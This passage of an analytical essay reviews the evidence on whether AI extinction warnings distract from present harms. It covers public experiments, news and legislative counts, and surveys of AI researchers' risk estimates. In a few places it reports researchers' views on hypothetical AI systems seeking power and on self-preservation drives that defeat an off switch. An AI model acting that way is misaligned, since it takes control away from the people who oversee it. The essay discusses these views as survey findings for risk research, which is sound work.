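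Either could be true without the other. For example, a senator might care as much as before about false arrests but spend time in briefings on superintelligence.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

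Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers to society, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

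The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Across the three studies, the researchers tested 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many tests, some results will look real by chance. The adjusted P value accounts for this, and researchers usually call an effect real only when that value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
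|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
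| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases, and in Study 1 people also became clearly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms. If people had only a limited amount of worry, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Whichever headlines they read, people still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that extinction stories raise concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms.

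The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It suggests that extinction stories might make ordinary harms look small by comparison, which is close to what the critics fear. But the effect did not appear in the larger Study 3. That study's published figures are compatible with a drop of roughly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

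Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, roughly the same as the impact of immediate harms. This is odd, because anyone picturing the death of every human being would surely have rated its impact far higher than that of biased software. Either the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference, or many participants didn't take the scenario literally, in which case the experiments are weaker evidence about readers who do.

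The headlines also gave participants little exposure to the subject, and the researchers asked their questions only once, so months of coverage might have a different effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people to find messages that would mobilise the public. Existential risk did worst, while jobs and children did best. If extinction stories move people so little, they probably can't displace much concern about anything else. But both studies came before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and people may take the subject more seriously now.

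In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because the participants were members of the public who rated risks without having to choose between them. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose which to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

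### An hour of argument at Harvard

In March 2026, a Harvard audience heard a much longer discussion of extinction risk. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

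These people's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was already 50.5% before the event, and it rose to 56.9% afterward. Both figures are approximate because people picked from ranges such as 40–60%. They were also told to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

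Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average rise was 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight didn't change theirs. Because the groups had arrived with similar estimates, the newcomers ended the evening more worried than the experts, rather than catching up with better-informed people.

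The audience chose to attend a talk with that title, so it wasn't a representative sample of the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement's wording on priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience therefore wasn't typical even of Harvard. The comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room, including 40 who answered only beforehand, and some of those may have left unconvinced. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study.

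An hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried about AI extinction risk, at least immediately afterward. The survey had no questions about present harms, so it is unknown whether this new worry replaced an old one.

### News coverage, laws and money

There is little evidence on the institutional version. Researchers have counted articles and bills, which shows how attention is divided but not how it would have been divided if nobody had warned of extinction. Timing doesn't settle the matter either, since investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and talk of extinction both grew quickly in 2023. Some critics think the talk contributed to the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry.

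Extinction had not taken over news coverage of AI's harms by late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned negative effects of AI, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy in 32.9%. Environmental damage came last at 1.9%, which supports critics who think the press neglects the water and energy that data centres use.

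These figures are approximate, because the researchers could use only English-language articles outside paywalls and relied on a language model to classify them. About 15% of the 1,060 classifications they checked were plainly wrong. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page.

In the same data, right-wing outlets wrote about existential risks more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and about environmental damage less often (0.7% against 2.4%). This could be distraction, but right-wing outlets may also be less interested in environmental damage, whatever its cause. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), makes politics the more likely explanation. It found that right-wing American outlets, whose coverage of AI safety centred on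 mass harm and extinction, also wrote about discrimination and toxic content more than any other group did. Much of that coverage was about bias against conservatives.

American lawmakers have not dropped present harms either. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents, proposed or enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The danger closest to the extinction scenario, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, came up in 38 of them. Privacy came up in 184 and unfair discrimination in 87. But inequality and worse jobs came up in only 36, and environmental harm in 38.

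A critic could answer that 123 documents mention dangerous capabilities, more than mention discrimination. But that category includes help with weapons and hacking, which worries many people who never think about extinction. The critic could also point out that 10 of the 38 documents on conflicting goals set out detailed measures, compared with 2 of the 38 on environmental harm. An AI model classified these documents too, and MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same data, warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a text merely uses the language of governance.

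State legislatures lean further towards present harms. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Bills on the most powerful general-purpose models made up 2.9% of the total and "AI safety" bills 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for automated or high-risk decisions about people, 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health. The real imbalance is probably greater, because the count leaves out changes to criminal law. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) lists deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images among the main themes of that year's bills. No state passed a law on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful models until 2025, when California and New York did, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

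Counting bills is an imperfect measure of attention because some bills take up much more time than others. California's SB 1047, which the big AI companies fought over, may well have used more of the state government's time than a dozen bills on chatbots. Measuring this time would require records of hearings, staff hours and lobbying.

Government actions just after the 2023 extinction statement are mixed evidence of distraction. President Biden's executive order that October covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later focused on extreme risks, which fits the critics' account better. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate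 issues.

The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, had promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labour and the arts. Funding for such work was evidently still available after two years of prominent extinction warnings. There is no comparable total for extinction research, so the pledge doesn't show which kind of work gets more money. It also doesn't show whether the foundations would have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

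The critics' most plausible complaint may be that work on superintelligence draws talented graduates away from work on present harms such as false arrests. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a belief among researchers on present harms that the alignment community is better organised, recruits students more effectively and gets sympathisers into influential jobs. Some people on the alignment side deny any such imbalance. Even without work on superintelligence, some of those graduates would have gone into finance or advertising instead, but nobody has counted how many.

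## Surveys that ask researchers for a probability

The remaining charge is that experts in general do not share the fear. The main evidence on this is the ESPAI, a survey in which Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ask AI researchers how likely they think a disaster is. They have kept most questions the same since 2016, so readers can compare answers given eight years apart.

### Who took part

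AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published, not by reputation. For the first round, it contacted 1,634 researchers who had recently published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 it drew on the same two conferences but invited only a random half of the authors, because another research team was surveying the other half.

The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was much bigger. The researchers added three more conferences and a journal, collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They offered $50 to a small pilot group, which replied at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid group, and then extended the offer to everyone.

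The latest round of the survey ran in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, the organizers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake.

| Round | Where the authors had published | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
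| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | Not asked directly |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, since the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents. The 2024 answers are also two years old, and nobody knows how the same people would answer after the events of 2026.

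### How the wording changes the answers

In every round, the organisers have asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers in 2016 as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for a separate outcome. By 2022 the median for extremely good had halved to 10%, while the median for extremely bad was still 5%.

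In 2022 the organisers added more direct questions. The general one asks for the probability that AI advances will lead to extinction or to disempowerment that is just as lasting and severe. Another version replaces AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. Each person gets only one of the three, chosen at random. These are the results for 2023:

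| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

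Some of these differences make sense. A disaster within 100 years should be less likely than a disaster at any time, and the answers for it are a little lower. But losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Researchers asked the narrower question still gave slightly higher answers, perhaps because the mention of losing control made a disaster easier to imagine.

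The first question produced the lowest estimates, with a mean of 9%, even though it assumes that extremely capable AI exists, which should, if anything, have made its estimates the highest. People probably assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

So the wording affects how much concern researchers report, but doesn't eliminate it. The organisers were open about this from the start, and the summary of the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the range from 37.8% to 51.4% rather than only the highest figure.

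Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin described the 2022 survey less carefully in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that over 700 researchers had been asked about future AI risk, and that half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader would have thought that 700 people had estimated that chance, but only 162 answered the question about losing control, which had a median of 10%, and another 149 answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which had a median of 5%. The claim wasn't far off, though, since 48% of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects.

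In 2023 about 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct questions about extinction, but critics have wrongly supposed that most respondents skipped them. AI Impacts explains in its October 2025 FAQ that the response counts look small because the organisers show most questions to only some of the respondents.

### Medians and means

Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 111, divided by seven, or about 16%. The real results for the general question in 2023 were similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

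The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If the most worried of the seven changed their answer from 60% to 100%, the mean would rise to about 22% but the median would still be 5%. The median is therefore better for describing a typical researcher. The mean makes more sense for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right and needs a single number to act on. Both figures are accurate, so people can quote the mean to alarm others or the median to reassure them without saying anything false.

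A median can also jump when one answer changes. If one of the two researchers who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median of the seven answers would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen by less than one percentage point. Much the same thing happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, to the 18.3% that Portfolio.hu gives for 2024. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023.

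The median can double after a small shift in answers because people favor round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, the median stays at 5% until about half of the group says 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. Either researchers became somewhat more worried or a somewhat more worried group replied, but the headline "AI researchers are twice as worried as last year" would be misleading.

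### Funders and affiliations

Scientific American reported in 2024 that some AI researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm, partly because of its funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and the 2023 paper also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn. These funders support much of the work on extinction risk and would presumably welcome evidence that experts take it seriously.

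Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has no need to please anyone. This isn't very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the subject. Her better reply is that much of the money goes to the respondents, and it would be strange to spend about $100,000 making the sample less biased to please people who wanted it biased.

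Outsiders can also check the work, because the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers. The paper passed peer review at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which also published the 2016 round. Funders might still influence which topics get a survey.

Respondents might also recognise the organisers and guess what the survey is about. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with no logo. Each version got replies from between 8% and 9% of people, before reminders raised the total. She admits this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

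### Are the questions leading?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that tell people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, an assumption not every researcher shares.

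The five-outcome question makes this assumption, but the three direct questions don't, and respondents gave higher answers to those. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could have answered 0%. The organisers also showed half of the respondents a list of more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the organisers asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. This is a good objection, because two researchers who both say 10% may have different disasters in mind, and one might change their answer after hearing the other's.

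Other answers suggest that many respondents were not picturing the usual scenario of a machine that seizes control. In 2023 the organisers asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. A respondent could still think it likely enough to justify a 5% or 10% estimate of disaster, but some may have been thinking of misuse by people or a gradual loss of control.

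Grace says she combined extinction with permanent disempowerment to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. But she concedes there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. Critics may well be right that most AI researchers don't put literal extinction at 10%, and these figures can't be used to refute them.

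Asking for a percentage might make the answers too high. People who aren't used to very small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which other researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the odds of extinction in the same form. The estimates were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages.

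Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5%. She is also right that the many answers well above 10% can hardly be clumsy ways of writing tiny numbers. The 5% answers are harder to interpret, because people might also write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. The experiment involved college graduates, who may be less comfortable with probabilities than AI researchers, and in October 2025 Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the next ESPAI sample would help settle the matter.

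### The people who did not answer

Some respondents quit partway through, but too few to affect the results much. Grace considers the worst case for 2023, in which the 5% who quit early and another 5% who reached the last extinction question but skipped it were the least worried respondents. The median would still have been 5%.

The same reasoning is much less comforting for people who never replied. In 2024, about 760 of the 1,489 people who answered a direct question gave at least 10%. The true share among all 19,874 people invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if nobody else would have given at least 10%, to about 96%, if everybody else would have. Some people were invited by mistake, but even if they made up 23% of the whole list, as they did of those who replied, the range would still be about 5% to 95%.

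Neither extreme is believable, because either would mean that people's opinions about AI risk almost completely determined whether they answered an email. It is more useful to calculate how smaller differences in response rates would affect the result. If people who would say at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share was about 34% instead of 51%. If they were half as likely to reply, it was about 68%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply.

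The claim that most researchers put the risk at at least 1% is more robust. About three in four respondents did so in 2024, and researchers who hold this view would be a minority of those invited only if they were over three times as likely to reply as the others.

A ninefold difference seems very unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that extinction would come up. The $50 also gave people who didn't care about the subject a reason to take part.

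The best check is to look at respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to be AI safety enthusiasts or to have joined the survey to make a point about the subject. In 2023 their median answer to the direct questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median among those who had thought about it a lot was 9%. Only about one respondent in ten had given it "a great deal" of thought.

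This shows that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median, but it can't show how many sceptics, like Dietterich, stayed away. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have said less than 10% on the general question, the share giving at least 10% would have fallen only from 47% to about 40%. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people out of thousands used it, which is too few to tell us much. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to.

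Grace and her colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and women 66% as common, though women made up only about a tenth of either group. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median of 5%. People in Asia were less likely to reply, and respondents who took their first degree there had a median of 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried.

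Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that the people who answer such emails are probably more junior. She was right, since researchers whose work had been cited at least 1,000 times were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But those who did take part were about as worried as everyone else. On the five-outcome question, 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, for people who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

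Mitchell's other criticism, that the organisers left out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT, is harder to answer. Their absence made people who study the technology's present harms less likely to be invited. AI Impacts found that researchers from the four venues it added in 2023 gave similar answers to those from the original two, but none of the four venues specialises in ethics. The survey's results therefore apply to people who publish at the main technical venues, not to everyone who could reasonably claim to be an expert on AI.

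The 15% response rate may be normal for a survey of this size, as AI Impacts argues, but the sample can still be biased, and the rate had dropped to 10% by 2024. Most of these checks are from 2023, so they are weaker evidence about the latest round. Suppose researchers who would give a probability of at least 10% were up to twice as likely to reply as the others, or as little as half as likely. That range seems generous given the differences the team measured, and it implies that between about a third and two-thirds of the people invited in 2024 would have given at least 10%.

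### Can AI researchers predict the future of AI?

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Dietterich doubts that most of them were "performing a careful risk analysis". The organisers estimated that the whole 2023 survey would take about 16 minutes, and respondents did not have to explain their answers.

The researchers' forecasts about AI progress are inconsistent. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the organisers asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. People asked how likely the first milestone was by certain years gave answers that implied it was 34 years away, while people asked to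 name the years for certain probabilities put it 17 years away.

We can now check one of their forecasts against events. In 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest. AI had solved one by 2026. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, but this works only if some are too high and others too low. Most of the guesses about mathematics were evidently too late.

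The researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which might mean that people have less time to make it safe, but this doesn't show whether their estimates of disaster are too low or too high. Superforecasters have given much lower estimates of disaster than AI researchers. Grace calls the survey figures rough estimates and says that more dedicated study of the risk would be better than acting on the exact numbers.

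### What the researchers agree on

The surveys are good evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and many optimistic researchers share the concern. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The surveys don't show that AI researchers have found the risk to be 5%, 10% or 18%. The answers are too far apart for most of them to be right, and being in the middle doesn't make the median a measurement of the risk.

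The share of surveyed researchers who want society to give AI safety research higher priority was 49% in 2016, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The organisers define this research broadly, as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, so someone who cares only about present harms could also support it. In 2023 they showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

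The researchers who estimated these risks disagree about whether to slow AI progress. When the organisers asked in 2024 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower", the option closest to a halt, had risen from 5% but was still only 9%.

Most of the researchers worry more about something other than extinction. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% and 43% thought the same of two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers name their own main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.hu.

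Sceptics could also make more use of a 2023 survey question, seldom mentioned in newspapers, about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 respondents, 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% answered "to a large extent". Most researchers in the survey therefore think that much of the worry about AI is confused, although most also think there is at least a 5% chance that AI will turn out extremely badly.

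## Surveys that ask researchers other questions

The ESPAI asks how likely extinction is, so everyone who takes it has to consider the possibility, if only briefly. But researchers seldom mention extinction when they are free to name any danger.

### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team included Jack Stilgoe, one of the critics who think extinction talk is a distraction. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers in an online repository since 2020, emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or other research organisations.

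The team read the 3,718 answers to the open question and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. An answer could count in up to three of them. These are some of the results:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
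| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, fewer than named exaggerated claims about AI. That figure leaves out some people with closely related fears, because the team counted disempowerment, alignment and superintelligence separately. But adding those categories brings the total to only 10.4%, and some of the answers in them were about milder problems.

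Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because respondents could give only one main worry. When the same survey let them tick several possible harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew (2025). Only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry and only 4.0% named privacy, so a harm can concern many researchers even if few name it as their main worry.

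For the same reason, the UCL result doesn't contradict the ESPAI's 10% median from later that year. A researcher might give AI a 10% chance of ending in disaster and be almost certain that it will spread false information. If asked for a single worry, they could easily choose the problem that is already happening. In the ESPAI itself, many more respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

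Sceptics can still use the result to question the 10% figure. A 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, so it would be strange for someone who firmly believed in it to worry more about fake news. Many researchers may not hold their probabilities very firmly, or they may be thinking of something milder than everyone dying, or much further in the future. We can't tell which from the two surveys, but either would be a reason to be cautious about the 10%.

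The UCL survey refutes the idea that extinction is the field's leading worry. Only a very biased sample would change that conclusion. Even if people who would have named existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be only about 7%.

The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts points out that the UCL team's response rate was about 4%, compared with 15% for the ESPAI in 2023. The UCL paper gives 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey, and the team analysed replies from only 4.3% of those emailed. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Both criticisms are fair, but the low response rate casts less doubt on the UCL team's main finding than on its exact percentages.

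O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data make this doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

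Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also named hype more often (7% compared with 4%). If AI companies encourage their staff to frighten people, they had not persuaded this group by 2024, though few of these researchers can have worked at the handful of companies that build the leading models.

A more recent but much smaller poll found similarly mixed views. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Most nevertheless thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI, and almost half expected its long-run effect on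 humanity to be good. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) apparently describes the same poll, and says that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development.

With so few respondents, each of these percentages could be off by about nine points even if the sample was random. "A major risk to humanity" could also include disasters that most people would survive. But the poll again shows researchers taking a danger seriously without ranking it first.

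### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

Researchers may also rank extinction low because they have never studied the argument that AI could cause it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts knew basic AI safety ideas and whether those who knew them were more concerned.

Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Field was a fellow there, and the fellowship paid for the study. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers. The published averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages are based on only seven people.

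Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts and four from ordinary machine learning. Of the respondents, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

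In the paper's results, at least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's summary mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.

People who don't know the term can still accept the idea. Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Specialised terms from other parts of the field are unfamiliar too. For example, 43% had at most heard the name of empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

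People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that correlation shows that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong, but on this measure it was weak.

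Field thinks some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. For example, a researcher who has never come across the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on may assume that an off switch solves the problem.

But the concern may come before the knowledge. People who find extinction plausible are more likely to read about it, learn the vocabulary and take jobs in AI safety than people who hear the argument once and find it silly. Similarly, people who know a lot of theology are probably more likely than others to believe in God, partly because believers are more likely to study it. Selection of this kind would produce the same correlation even if studying AI safety never changed anyone's mind.

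The claim that not knowing how AI works causes alarm is no better supported than the claim about complacency. A sceptic could make it by reversing Field's argument, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did.

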